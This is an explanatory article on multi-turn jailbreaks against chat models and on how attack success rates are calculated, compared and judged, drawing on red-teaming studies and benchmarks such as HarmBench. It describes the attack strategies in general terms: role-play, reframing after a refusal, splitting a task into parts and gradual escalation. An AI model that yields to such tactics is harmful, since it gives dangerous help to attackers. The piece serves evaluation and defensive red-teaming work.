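# Multi-turn jailbreak success rates on commercial chat models, and what they mean for enterprise red-teaming

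## What is a multi-turn jailbreak?

A multi-turn jailbreak is an attempt to get a chat model to break its rules over several messages in one conversation. A chat model is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that replies in text to what a person types. Its developer trains it to refuse some requests, such as those for help with malware or chemical weapons, and a jailbreak is a way of getting an answer anyway. A turn is one message and its reply. A single-turn attack fits into one message with no earlier conversation, and many of the best-known safety tests use only this kind. For both kinds of test, people usually quote the attack success rate (ASR), which is roughly the share of attempts that worked.

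Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of these attacks, give a more exact definition. It has three roles: an attacker, a target model, and a judge that scores the model's output against the attacker's goal. Write $s_t$ for the judge's score at turn $t$, $N$ for the largest number of turns the attacker may use, and $\tau$ for the score that counts as success. The jailbreak succeeds if

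$$\exists\, t \leq N \ \text{ such that } \ s_t \geq \tau.$$

So one bad reply anywhere in the conversation counts as a jailbreak, and whoever runs the test chooses $N$, $\tau$ and the judge. The definition covers only attacks made through conversation, which excludes tampering with the model, its safety training data or the computers it runs on.

### What the model receives

A chat model usually doesn't keep a conversation in memory between messages. Companies that build on Claude use an interface called the Messages API, which Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes as stateless, meaning that their software sends the full conversation each time. For example, it sends the tenth message along with the nine earlier ones and the nine replies. In a newer option, still in beta, Anthropic's servers store the conversation for a short while and the software sends only what is new. The reply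 still depends on the whole conversation.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, write this as

$$r_t = \mathcal{M}(q_t \mid H_{t-1}),$$

where $q_t$ is the new message, $r_t$ the reply, $\mathcal{M}$ the model and $H_{t-1}$ the history, meaning every earlier message together with every earlier reply. The model's own words are therefore part of the input to whatever it generates next. This is what makes chat useful, since a user can ask for a shorter version of something without pasting it in again. It is also what a multi-turn attack exploits.

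### Refusal training and filters

Developers make models refuse mainly by training. They collect requests, including hostile ones written by their own testers, compare possible answers to each, and adjust the model so that the preferred answer becomes more likely. For a harmful request, the preferred answer is a refusal. Anthropic's variant, Constitutional AI, builds the developer's safety principles into this stage (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025, *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*). The training produces a strong tendency to refuse rather than a hard-coded rule, and this tendency can fail when the input looks different enough from the training examples.

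Filters are separate programs that score the user's message before the model receives it, or the reply before the user sees it, and block whatever scores as harmful. Developers can also monitor accounts and ban users who repeatedly attempt jailbreaks. All of these measures, from refusal training to bans, are usually called "safeguards".

Both layers can easily detect a forbidden request made in one plain sentence, because everything that marks it as harmful is in one place. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) explains that a multi-turn attack can split the harm across turns, so that each message looks comparatively benign by itself. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, adds that the attacker can adapt each message to the last reply. A refusal therefore gives the attacker information about what to try next.

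For a filter that scores one message at a time, the difficulty is simple: the evidence is not in the message. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) concludes that a detector has to work over the dialogue history. Li and colleagues go a step further and distinguish three scopes that a monitor might cover: the current turn, the whole session, or several sessions linked together. The widest is necessary when an attacker puts the pieces of a task into separate conversations and combines the answers elsewhere, since no single conversation then contains the goal. (Strictly, that is no longer an attack within one conversation, though the literature often files it with the others.)

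It is less obvious why the model itself should have trouble, since it receives the whole history every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the early turns set up an innocent context and introduce assumptions that look harmless. By the time the request becomes specific, the model may have accepted part of the framing or already produced some of the material, which makes it less likely to refuse. They offer this as background to their experiments and do not test it directly, but it fits the way the model works, because a history full of cooperative replies makes another one more likely.

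Ordinary users, like attackers, start with general questions and get more specific, and they rephrase when a model misunderstands them. A developer therefore cannot simply treat a drifting conversation as a warning sign. A safeguard strict enough to stop every gradual approach would also stop many ordinary users.

### The kinds of multi-turn strategy

Cisco, the network equipment company, has a security research team that publishes some of the most widely quoted multi-turn figures. It used the same five strategies in both of its main studies, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, on models that anyone can download, and Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, on commercial ones. Going by the descriptions in Network World's *Cisco research finds standard AI safety benchmarks miss the real threat* (2026), they come to this:

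- Role-play: the attacker assumes a character or persona, which changes what seems appropriate for the model to answer.
- Ambiguity: the attacker keeps the wording vague or misleading and never states the harmful aim.
- Reframing after a refusal: when the model declines, the attacker returns with a different account of who is asking or why.
- Splitting a task into parts: the attacker asks for components that look innocuous separately, spread over several turns, and assembles the answers.
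- Gradual escalation: the attacker starts with something harmless and raises the request in small steps.

Cisco labels the last of these "Crescendo", which is also the name of a specific published attack, so a success rate for "Crescendo" may refer to either.

Cisco's categories can overlap. An attacker can escalate gradually while playing a character, and *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* notes that recent attack programs combine several tactics in one conversation. Li and colleagues instead classify attacks by how the attacker organises the plan: escalating a dialogue, revising the strategy after each reply, running several conversations and using what the attacker learns in each to guide the others, or splitting the goal across separate sessions. They let one attack carry several labels, which seems right. Cisco's list is useful for planning tests, but its five categories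 should not be read as separate weaknesses that each have their own fix.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to break its rules. In a prompt injection, outside text, such as a web page, an email or a document the model has to summarise, contains instructions, and the model follows them as if they came from someone entitled to give them. The user is often the victim and may never see the hostile text. Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking*, a post from a company that makes testing tools, says that jailbreaking targets the model's safety training, while injection targets the way an application handles outside data. It credits the distinction to the security researcher Simon Willison.

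Blue41's *Prompt Injection 101* points out that many people use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, and some standard references do not separate them either. OWASP, a non-profit whose lists of software risks many security teams use, puts jailbreaks under its entry for prompt injection. According to SC Media, OWASP counts any user prompt that changes a model's behaviour in unintended ways as prompt injection, including a simple request to ignore its guardrails. Cisco's framework has a separate entry for jailbreaks, but its definition of direct prompt injection also covers users who manipulate their prompts to get past safety constraints.

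People confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection partly because the definitions overlap. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *prompt injection* as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. The wording comes from NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). If a customer persuades a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's instructions, the attack fits this definition, because the customer's message is untrusted input and the shop is the more trusted party. It is also a jailbreak, because the customer is a user working against the rules. Readers who see a success rate for "prompt injection" therefore need to check who wrote the hostile text. A model that resists its own users well may still follow an instruction buried in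 a document, so testing one kind of attack gives little evidence about the other.

### Who tests, and what each can see and change

Four groups run these tests. They have very different access, so their results answer different questions.

Model developers, the companies that train the models, have the most access. They can inspect a model's internals, its filters and the traffic on their own services, and they can retrain the model when they find a failure. OpenAI, for example, brings in outside testers before a broad release and publishes a system card, which describes the risks the company looked for, the test results and what it did about them. Developers cannot easily test every product that their customers will build.

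Outside researchers usually have to study a commercial model as a black box. In the setting that Zhang and colleagues describe, the attacker sees only the text of the replies and has no access to the model's parameters, its safety classifiers or its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). Researchers can vary the attack but not the target, and when a request fails they often cannot tell whether the model's training or a filter stopped it. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, researchers can instead run the model on their own machines and examine its internals.

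Security vendors such as Cisco have much the same access to commercial models, and they often keep their test material private. The single-turn prompts in *Death by a Thousand Prompts* came from a proprietary database, so outsiders cannot repeat that part of the study exactly. Vendors also sell protection. In a post about its 2026 results, Cisco argues that the security perimeter has to move outside the model, then mentions its own product that would sit there. The conclusion may well be right, but Cisco stands to gain from it. Conley and Chang acknowledge another limitation, which is that they measured base models without the system prompts, content filters and other software that surround a model in a finished product.

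That surrounding software belongs to the deployer, the company that builds an application on someone else's model. The deployer chooses the model and its settings, writes the system prompt, connects the data and tools, and can add filters and limits. Amy Chang of Cisco told Help Net Security, in *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, that such extra layers reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. The deployer can also keep logs, and some APIs return useful details for them. When Claude refuses, for example, Anthropic's API reports which policy category triggered the refusal. The deployer of a closed commercial model can't change the model's underlying training, but it is the only party that can test the whole deployed system as users will encounter it.

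With open-weight models, more of the safety work falls to the deployer, who can retrain the model to refuse more and may need to. Chang, Conley and colleagues quote Meta's statement that developers who use its Llama models are "in the driver seat to tailor safety", and Mistral's that its Large-2 model has no moderation mechanisms. A company that adopts such a model without adding safeguards may not realise that it has taken on this work.

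### HarmBench

All of these testers need a list of things to ask for, and if each group writes its own, nobody can compare the results. *HarmBench* (2024) was an attempt to create a shared list. It is a public benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a fixed way of scoring them, and it was released with a first comparison of 18 attack methods against 33 models. The list has 510 entries, called behaviours, each describing something a model should not produce.

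*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) explains that HarmBench's list groups behaviours by subject and by form. The subjects include cybercrime, misinformation, and chemical and biological harm. Some behaviours are plain requests, while others place the harmful aim in a realistic context, concern copyright, or involve images as well as text. HarmBench also supplies a judge, a classifier trained to approximate human decisions about whether a reply actually contains the harmful content.

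Each HarmBench behaviour specifies a goal but not how to attack the model. HarmBench itself tests in single turns, but multi-turn studies take its goals and pursue each one through a conversation. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, use a subset of 159 behaviours that earlier multi-turn work had also used, with judges taken from other studies. Two papers that report results "on HarmBench" may therefore share only some of their goals, and can differ in the attack, the number of turns and the judge.

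## How is an attack success rate calculated?

An attack success rate is a fraction, so it depends on what the tester counts as a success and what total they divide by. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name suggests the share of attacks that worked, but jailbreak studies generally report the share of goals that the attacker achieved. A goal might be to obtain a guide to building a phishing website, and the attacker may have one attempt at it or several hundred.

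### One test from start to finish

To measure how well a chat model resists multi-turn attacks, a tester first chooses a set of harmful goals, often from HarmBench. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the 159 goals that remain from the 320 text items in HarmBench's test set after excluding those that concern copyright or come with a surrounding context. Strictly, the result describes only those 159 goals. To generalize to other harmful requests, the tester has to assume that the goals are a fair sample of harmful requests.

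The tester then fixes the exact version of the target model, any system prompt, the maximum reply length, and the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. Feng and colleagues used no system prompt and a temperature of 1. A temperature of 0 is supposed to produce the same reply every time, but on commercial services it doesn't always do so. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature 0. The replies were identical 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time for Sonnet 4.6. So even at temperature 0, one run is only a sample of what a model might do.

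The next factor is the attack budget, which is how much the attacker is allowed to try. Zhang and colleagues limit the number of turns in a conversation, retries, total exchanges with the target, and strategies the attacker may sample. Retries are easy to overlook because an attack program can often take back a refused message and send a reworded one from the same point, or roll the conversation back to an earlier turn. The finished conversation may then show five turns even though the program sent twenty messages.

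With all this fixed, the tester runs the conversations. After each reply the attack program goes on, retries, starts again or stops. Some programs write every message before the conversation begins, while others write each one in response to the last reply. A judge scores the results, either with a plain yes or no or with a grade from 1 to 5. The judge may see a single reply or the whole conversation. (Judges make mistakes, and budgets differ between studies, which matters a great deal when someone compares two published rates.)

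The tester now has to combine the verdicts into one number, a step Chouldechova and colleagues call aggregation. In their literature review, they found that papers often define this step ambiguously and leave it out of the published code. Readers usually can't reconstruct it unless the tester logged the individual results, so it is worth keeping every message, reply and verdict.

### Messages, conversations or goals

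Suppose a small hypothetical test has four goals. The attacker gets three conversations per goal and at most five messages in each, with no retries, and ends a conversation as soon as the judge rules that the attack has succeeded.

| Goal | Conversation 1 | Conversation 2 | Conversation 3 | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | success at message 2 | success at message 4 | failure | 11 |
| B | failure | success at message 5 | failure | 15 |
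| C | failure | failure | failure | 15 |
| D | failure | failure | success at message 4 | 14 |

The attacker sent 55 messages in 12 conversations, and four of the conversations ended in a harmful reply. The tester could report any of these:

- 4 of 55 messages, or 7%
- 4 of 12 conversations, or 33%
- 3 of 4 goals, or 75%

An attack success rate can be calculated per message, per conversation or per goal, and all three are correct. The rate per message is the least useful for multi-turn attacks, because early messages often only prepare for later ones. It also falls when an attacker uses more messages to reach the same result, which makes a patient attacker look less dangerous. The rate per conversation estimates the chance that one fresh attempt works. The rate per goal is the share of goals a persistent attacker achieves, and for a fixed set of goals it can't fall as the attacker holds more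 conversations.

The same table gives yet another rate if its three columns stand for three different strategies. The second strategy achieved two of the four goals, more than either of the others, so the best single strategy has a rate of 50%. Chouldechova and colleagues note that some papers use "Top-1" to mean the rate of the best single strategy (50% here), while others use it to mean the share of goals that at least one strategy achieved (75%).

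### One attempt or many

Studies that count goals can make the number of attempts explicit by writing ASR@N, the share of harmful goals achieved at least once in $N$ attempts. With $K$ goals, let $s_{i,j}$ be 1 if attempt $j$ on goal $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. The definition that Feng and colleagues use is equivalent to

$$\text{ASR@}N = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \max(s_{i,1}, \dots, s_{i,N})\right].$$

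The maximum is 1 if any attempt succeeds, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many repetitions of the test. ASR@1 allows one attempt per goal. Feng and colleagues say that a plain "ASR" usually means ASR@1, but definitions vary across the literature, so it isn't safe to assume this.

If each conversation counts as one attempt, the invented test has an ASR@3 of 75%. The tester could calculate ASR@1 from only the first conversation on each goal, which gives 25%, but it is better to use all twelve conversations, which gives 33%. For ASR@2, the tester calculates the probability that two conversations drawn at random from a goal's three include a success. This probability is 100% for goal A, 67% for goals B and D, and 0% for goal C, so ASR@2 is the average, 58%. The method comes from research on models that write code, and it works only up to the number of attempts the tester made on each goal.

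### Why the average hides the spread

ASR@N can't be calculated from ASR@1 alone. Suppose every goal has a 10% chance of success at each attempt. Ten independent attempts all fail with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, so ten attempts achieve about 65% of the goals. If instead a tenth of the goals succeed every time and the rest never do, ASR@1 is still 10%, but ASR@N is also 10% for any number of attempts.

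For a given average success rate per attempt, ASR@N is highest when all goals are equally hard. When difficulty varies, extra attempts are wasted on goals that have already succeeded and on goals that never will. If attempts are independent, calculating $1-(1-p)^N$ from a published average $p$ therefore gives an upper bound, and the true figure may be far lower.

Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect in real models. They gave 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 combinations of randomness settings, and collected 49 replies to each request under each combination. The success rate of a single reply stayed at around 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature. Many individual requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance to a small one. Even a small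 chance per try makes success likely over enough tries. A request with a 1% chance per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, the number allowed in one published attack.

### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

To predict ASR@N without making all $N$ attempts, a tester needs to know how the chance of success varies across goals. Feng and colleagues model this variation with a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and can take many shapes. Two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, set its shape, and its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. When $\alpha$ is below 1, many goals have a chance of success close to zero.

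If a goal has a chance $\theta$ of success per attempt, $N$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-\theta)^N$. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the share of goals that the attacker still hasn't achieved. For large $N$ it comes to approximately

$$1 - \text{ASR@}N \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\, N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The part in front doesn't depend on $N$, so $\alpha$ alone sets the speed: ten times as many attempts multiply the remaining share by $10^{-\alpha}$. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small $\alpha$ means fast growth in risk, but their formula implies the opposite.)

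The next table compares three ways for ASR@1 to be 10%. The middle row uses $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 3.6$.

| How the chances are spread | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal has a 10% chance | 10% | 65% | almost 100% |
| The chances follow the Beta distribution | 10% | 43% | 75% |
| A tenth always succeed, the rest never | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In practice, the tester makes $n$ attempts on every goal, counts the successes for each one, and finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make those counts most likely. The tester has also measured ASR@n directly and can use it to replace the constant in front. This gives what Feng and colleagues call the anchored estimate:

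$$\text{ASR@}N = 1 - (1 - \text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

For example, if the attacker achieves 60% of goals in 100 attempts and $\alpha = 0.4$, 40% of goals remain. Going to 1,000 attempts multiplies that share by $0.1^{0.4}$, or about 0.40, which leaves 16%. The predicted ASR@1000 is therefore about 84%. Reaching 90% would take $100 \times (0.4/0.1)^{1/0.4}$, or 3,200 attempts.

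To test the method, Feng and colleagues measured the true ASR@1000 by making 10,000 attempts on each of the 159 goals for 12 combinations of attack, target and judge. They then predicted ASR@1000 from a sample of only 100 of those attempts per goal. The anchored estimate was wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average, against 12.04 for a baseline that used each goal's observed success rate without adjustment. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but its twelve listed errors average 1.66.) The baseline does badly because it gives a goal with no successes in 100 attempts a zero chance of success. For example, when an attack that makes random changes to the text was used on GPT-4.1-mini, the true ASR@1000 was 92.6%. The baseline predicted 77.2% and the anchored estimate 89.4%.

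Differences in $\alpha$ can also change which attack looks stronger as the number of attempts grows. On a single attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, that random-change attack was less successful than one that adds machine-generated text to the end of a request. By 15 attempts it was ahead, and at 1,000 it had achieved 93% of the goals, compared with 75% for the other attack. The fitted value of $\alpha$ was 0.37 for the random-change attack and 0.16 for the other.

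These predictions warrant some caution. The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations, was marginal in one and failed in two. The remaining errors were mostly underestimates, which make a model look safer than it is. The targets were GPT-4.1-mini and a small Llama model, because the most expensive frontier models were beyond the study's budget.

The Beta distribution also gives every goal some chance of success, so the predicted ASR@N always approaches 100% as N grows. If a filter blocks certain goals every time, the real rate levels off below 100%. Feng and colleagues offer an extension with a separate share of unbreakable goals, but that share is hard to measure because 100 failures look the same whether the chance of success is zero or one in ten thousand. In the worked example, if all the goals that remained unbroken after 100 attempts were unbreakable,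 ASR@1000 would be 60% rather than 84%.

### What counts as an independent attempt

The anchored estimate assumes that attempts on the same goal are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the next one's chance of success. This is reasonable for the attacks Feng and colleagues tested, because they were all single-turn and each attempt started with an empty conversation.

Turns within one conversation are not independent. The first four turns may give the fifth a high chance of success, or almost none if the model kept refusing. Treating a ten-turn conversation as ten attempts and putting $N = 10$ into the formula is therefore a mistake.

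A tester using the formula for multi-turn attacks should count each whole conversation, started afresh, as one attempt. Even then the assumption can fail. Some attack programs use what they learned in one conversation to plan the next, so their attempts improve and the formula may predict too low a rate. On a live service, however, the provider may ban the account after fifty attempts, and the other 950 never happen. The error of 1.66 points doesn't cover either case.

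### When every attempt must succeed

ASR@N gives the attacker credit for a goal after a single success. Monteuuis and colleagues propose the opposite rule, which they call Consistency for Attack Success. An attack prompt counts only if all $k$ evaluations find the result harmful:

$$\text{CAS}(r, k) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} r_j,$$

where $r_j$ is 1 for a harmful verdict and 0 otherwise. One harmless verdict makes the whole product zero. The ASR is then the share of prompts for which the product is 1.

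Counting an attack as successful if any attempt works can give a very different rate for the same model than requiring every attempt to work. If each of ten independent attempts has a 50% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 99.9%, and the probability that all ten succeed is 0.1%.

The at-least-one rule measures whether a persistent attacker will eventually succeed. For most harmful goals, this is what a developer should worry about, since an attacker needs the answer only once. The all-attempts rule measures whether a particular attack works reliably. A researcher might use it to check whether a reported success was a fluke, and a company might use it to choose prompts for a regression test, a fixed test that it repeats after each change. A low all-attempts rate is not evidence that a model is safe, because a model could score close to zero even if every attacker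 succeeded within a few tries.

Monteuuis and colleagues applied their rule to open-weight models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Going from one evaluation to ten lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points, and one attack's ASR fell from 96% to 80%. They attribute the drop to the judges, which were language models running with some randomness. When they set the judge's temperature to 0, the ASR was the same for one evaluation as for ten. So in these experiments the rule mostly revealed inconsistent judging of borderline replies.

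From this, the paper concludes that a single verdict inflates the ASR, and it recommends more than five verdicts for an unbiased figure. This seems too strong. A judge that correctly recognises a harmful reply 95% of the time would do so ten times in a row only about 60% of the time, so requiring ten harmful verdicts also discards real successes. The size of the study is unclear too, since the paper refers to ten prompts in one place and 1,000 in another. None of the targets was a commercial model. The paper's more modest recommendation, that studies report the judge's temperature and how many harmful verdicts they required, is easier to accept.

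### How uncertain is the rate?

Any ASR from a limited number of goals is an estimate. Testers usually express the uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that should capture the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula. For a rate $\hat{p}$ from $n$ independent yes-or-no results, the interval is

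$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}.$$

The standard error of an attack success rate p measured over n goals is √(p(1 − p)/n). If an attacker achieves 60% of 159 goals, the standard error is 3.9 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 68%.

This formula rests on the central limit theorem (CLT), which needs a large sample. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small tests for which they knew the true rate. With 100 questions per test, the supposed 95% intervals contained the truth only 92.5% of the time. The formula breaks down completely when every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, because the standard error is then zero and the interval has no width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which Monteuuis and colleagues also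 use:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

In the invented test, the attacker achieved three goals out of four. The Wilson interval runs from 30% to 95%, because four goals are too few for a precise estimate.

Repeated attempts on the same goal are not independent, because some goals are easier than others. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts on each of ten goals, and five of the goals always succeed while the other five never do. Treating these as 100 independent results gives a standard error of 5 points. The correct method calculates the standard error from the variation among the ten goals' success rates, which gives about 17 points. Miller found a similar gap in a reading-comprehension test where several questions shared each passage. Accounting for the groups made the standard error about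 three times as large. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for groups is also unreliable for small tests, and they prefer a Bayesian model that includes the groups.

Predicted rates need intervals too, which Feng and colleagues calculate from the uncertainty in $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ in the earlier example were 0.4 with a standard error of 0.05, the prediction of 84% would have an interval from about 80% to 87%. This calculation treats the measured 60% at 100 attempts as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger.

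Perhaps the easiest result to misread is a test with no successes at all. If the true rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent trials all fail is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper limit is the rate at which this chance is 5%. Solving for it gives $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, a formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* sets out for small medical trials. For 100 trials the limit is 2.95%. A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require this rule for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. So zero successes in 100 independent trials still allow a true rate of about 3%. (The Wilson interval goes up to 3.7%, because it is two-sided and leaves only 2.5% above its upper end.)

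The upper limit assumes that the trials are independent. If attempts on the same goal tend to fail together, one hundred conversations about ten goals might be closer to ten trials than to a hundred, and the upper limit for ten trials with no successes is 26%. The limit also applies only to the kind of attack that the tester used. One hundred failures by a weak attack put a limit of about 3% on that attack's success rate, but a stronger attack could still succeed most of the time. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which gives guidance on assessing the harms of medical treatments, similarly advises readers who see a report of no harmful events to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them.

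## When can two attack success rates be compared?

A confidence interval accounts for chance, but two precise rates can still measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that this happens often in jailbreak research, and that many published claims about which model is safer or which attack is stronger don't follow from the rates they are based on.

The paper uses a drug trial to explain the problem. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard treatment. These numbers accurately describe the patients in the trial. A doctor who concludes that the drug is better is also claiming that the result would hold for other patients and that three-year survival matters more than side effects or cost. Now suppose the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the old one. The comparison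 would be worthless however many patients took part, because patients are more likely to survive two years than three.

An attack success rate estimates a quantity defined by the tester's threat model. Chouldechova and colleagues divide a threat model into three parts: a definition of which replies count as harmful, a population of harmful goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works, such as access and number of attempts. If any of these changes, the rate estimates a different quantity.

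From this they derive two conditions, both needed for a meaningful comparison. Conceptual coherence requires that the two rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare. The mismatched drug trial fails this condition. Measurement validity requires that each rate measure its quantity accurately, so the goals must represent the intended population and the judge must apply the intended definition of harm. A trial with matching time spans would still fail this second condition if its records listed some dead patients as alive.

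### Best of 392 against one attempt

In 2023, Huang and colleagues published an attack that leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the randomness settings the model uses to write its reply. They reported a success rate of 89% on a Llama 2 chat model, compared with 31% for an established attack that adds machine-generated text to the request.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two success rates were measured differently. The new attack collected 392 replies to every request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The older attack refined its added text over 500 steps and then collected a single reply. The new attack's 89% is therefore close to a success rate with 392 tries (ASR@392), while the older attack's 31% is a success rate with one (ASR@1). A fairer test would have let the older attack try 392 of the texts it produced during those steps. Without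 that test, the two figures don't show which attack is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues also measured how much repetition alone can raise a success rate. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreak methods, counting a goal as achieved if any of about 50 attempts succeeded. Their baseline, the plain request, got only one attempt and succeeded 31% of the time on a small Llama 2 model. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to that model 50 times each, with the randomness turned up, and the rate rose to 83%. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88%, and many of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, if a method doesn't clearly beat plain repetition, its success rate isn't evidence that the technique itself helps.

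The same 160 requests also have a problem with measurement validity. Chu and colleagues reported success rates of over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for political activities, which OpenAI's usage policy restricted. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found that a helpful answer would clearly break the policy in only one case. Seven requests were borderline and two were harmless. Several only asked whether the model could do something, so a "yes" would have counted as a successful attack even though the answer itself was harmless.

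Comparisons between categories of harm are also weak. If a model resists 90% of requests about one subject and 60% about another, the gap may arise because the second set of requests is easier to get answered. Testers calibrate the difficulty of the two sets only if they draw both from what real users ask.

### Five attacks with the same budget

Zhang and colleagues built MT-JailBench to test how much these choices matter for multi-turn attacks. They rebuilt five published attacks from interchangeable parts: a judge, an overall strategy, a component that writes messages, one that rewrites failed messages, and a controller that decides whether to continue, retry, restart or stop. The attacks are of these kinds:

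- Gradual escalation, which writes each message in response to the conversation so far.
- A planned chain, which prepares its messages in advance and backs up when the replies drift away from the goal.
- Foot-in-the-door, which prepares a series of small requests and relies on each agreement to make the next one likelier.
- An actor-based attack, which approaches the goal through people or things connected with it and switches to another if it fails.
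- A multi-agent attack, in which several models plan and revise different approaches.

All five attacks used the same 159 HarmBench goals against GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Llama 3 models. In the first round, each ran with the settings from its original paper, with up to 50 exchanges with the target. In the second, each was limited to ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts.

With a smaller budget, the planned chain's success rate on GPT-5 fell from 81.1% to 45.9%. The actor-based attack's rate fell by 20 to 36 percentage points on every target. Both attacks depend on abandoning a failing conversation and trying another path, which uses up exchanges. Gradual escalation's success rate hardly changed, and on GPT-4o it rose from 74.2% to 79.3%. A smaller budget shouldn't help an attacker, so this rise is probably variation between runs, since a five-point difference is well within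 chance for 159 goals.

The smaller budget isn't obviously fairer. A real attacker doesn't have to stop after ten exchanges, and ten are too few for an attack designed to search widely. The second round measures efficiency, while the first is closer to measuring what a patient attacker could achieve. Either can be the right thing to measure, as long as both success rates in a comparison measure the same thing.

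### The same attacks with three judges

Zhang and colleagues then went back to the larger budget and scored each attack in two ways. The first rate used the judge specified in the attack's own design. The second, stricter rate counted a success only if three judges agreed. Two of them, taken from the planned-chain and foot-in-the-door attacks, answer yes or no, and the third grades harmfulness on a five-point scale. On GPT-4o, foot-in-the-door's success rate fell from 86.8% with its own judge to 17.6% with all three. Gradual escalation fell by only nine points, and the multi-agent attack by 15.

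Success rates fell most for the two attacks with yes-or-no judges, which were more lenient. Foot-in-the-door's own judge gave it more than twice the success rate that the other yes-or-no judge did. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a judge designed for one attack becomes too favourable to it.

However, 17.6% may not be the true rate, because requiring several harmful verdicts also discards real successes. Some attacks may have stopped once their own lenient judge reported a success, when a few more messages would have produced a success under the strict one. The study had no human labels to settle this.

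With the smaller budget and all three judges, the order of the attacks changed:

| Attack | GPT-4o, original settings | GPT-4o, same budget and judges | GPT-5, original settings | GPT-5, same budget and judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned chain | 92.5% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| Multi-agent | 87.9% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 25.2% |
| Foot-in-the-door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 7.6% |
| Gradual escalation | 74.2% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 18.3% |
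| Actor-based | 64.8% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 10.7% |

Under equal conditions, gradual escalation rose from fourth place to first on GPT-4o, and from last to second on GPT-5, behind the multi-agent attack. A company that chose an attack for its own tests from the originally reported rates would have picked the planned chain, which came third on both models under equal conditions. With the planned chain, the gap between the two models' success rates was 11 points in the original settings and 33 under equal conditions.

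Zhang and colleagues kept the budget and judges fixed and swapped the other parts one at a time. The component that writes the messages made the most difference. The original rates could not have supported this finding about attacks.

### How judges go wrong

The simplest judge looks for a refusal phrase at the start of the reply and counts everything else as a success. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives the example of a request for an advertisement that persuades children to eat laundry detergent. The model instead warns parents to keep detergent away from children. Because the warning doesn't open with a standard refusal, the judge records a jailbreak.

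A language model acting as judge can make a similar mistake. In another of their examples, the request is for ways to mine cryptocurrency on hacked devices without detection, and the reply explains how to investigate a compromised wallet. The judge labels the reply a success because it matches the subject and begins helpfully, although it doesn't help the attacker.

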